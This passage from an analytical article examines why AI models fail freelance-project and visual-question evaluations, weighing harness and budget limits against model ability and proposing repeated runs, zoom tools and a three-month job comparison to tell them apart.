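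The budgets in the freelance tests may also have been too small. METR recommends spending at least twice what a person would cost, or about $1,200 for an average project. The Center allowed $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. But it set these limits high enough that most projects would finish without reaching them. Raising them would therefore change little unless the harness also gave the models a good way to use the money, such as more rounds of criticism.

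Both explanations are probably right about different failures. A harness can remind a model to check its work, but the fixes that follow reflect the model's own ability. Better reminders are unlikely to fix visual errors if the critic misreads the same picture. A harness also can't easily supply an employer's unwritten preferences. In Epoch's test, Fable 5.1 had many examples of the house style and still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

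The two tests also rank the models differently. GPT-6 Astra did better than Fable 5.2 on the easy questions, getting 83.4% of sets entirely right compared with 73.7%, but it passed only about half as many freelance projects. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but the comparison suggests that the reliability of a model's short answers may not predict how well it will complete a project.

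### Tests that could separate the explanations

Researchers could run one model on the same freelance projects several times each, with different harnesses and budgets. If the model completes a project on some runs but not others, it has the ability but uses it unreliably. If it fails on every run, under every generic harness and with plenty of money left, it more likely lacks something the project needs. The judges should also see a second freelancer's work, mixed in with the model's and unlabeled, to replace the guess of 50% to 100% with a measured human pass rate.

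For the easy questions, the same people should answer all four versions several times, on different days. The models should get a tool for enlarging parts of a picture, since people can lean in and look again. If the models' errors then mostly disappear, they had trouble seeing detail. If they enlarge the right part of the picture and still miscount the keys, the problem is how they interpret what they see.

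For the closest comparison with a job, an employer could give a model and a new hire the same documents, colleagues and assignments for three months and record how many corrections each piece of work needs. The new hire would probably need many corrections at first and fewer later. If the model began ahead but kept needing the same corrections, its exam scores would have measured what it knew on the first day but not its ability to learn the job.
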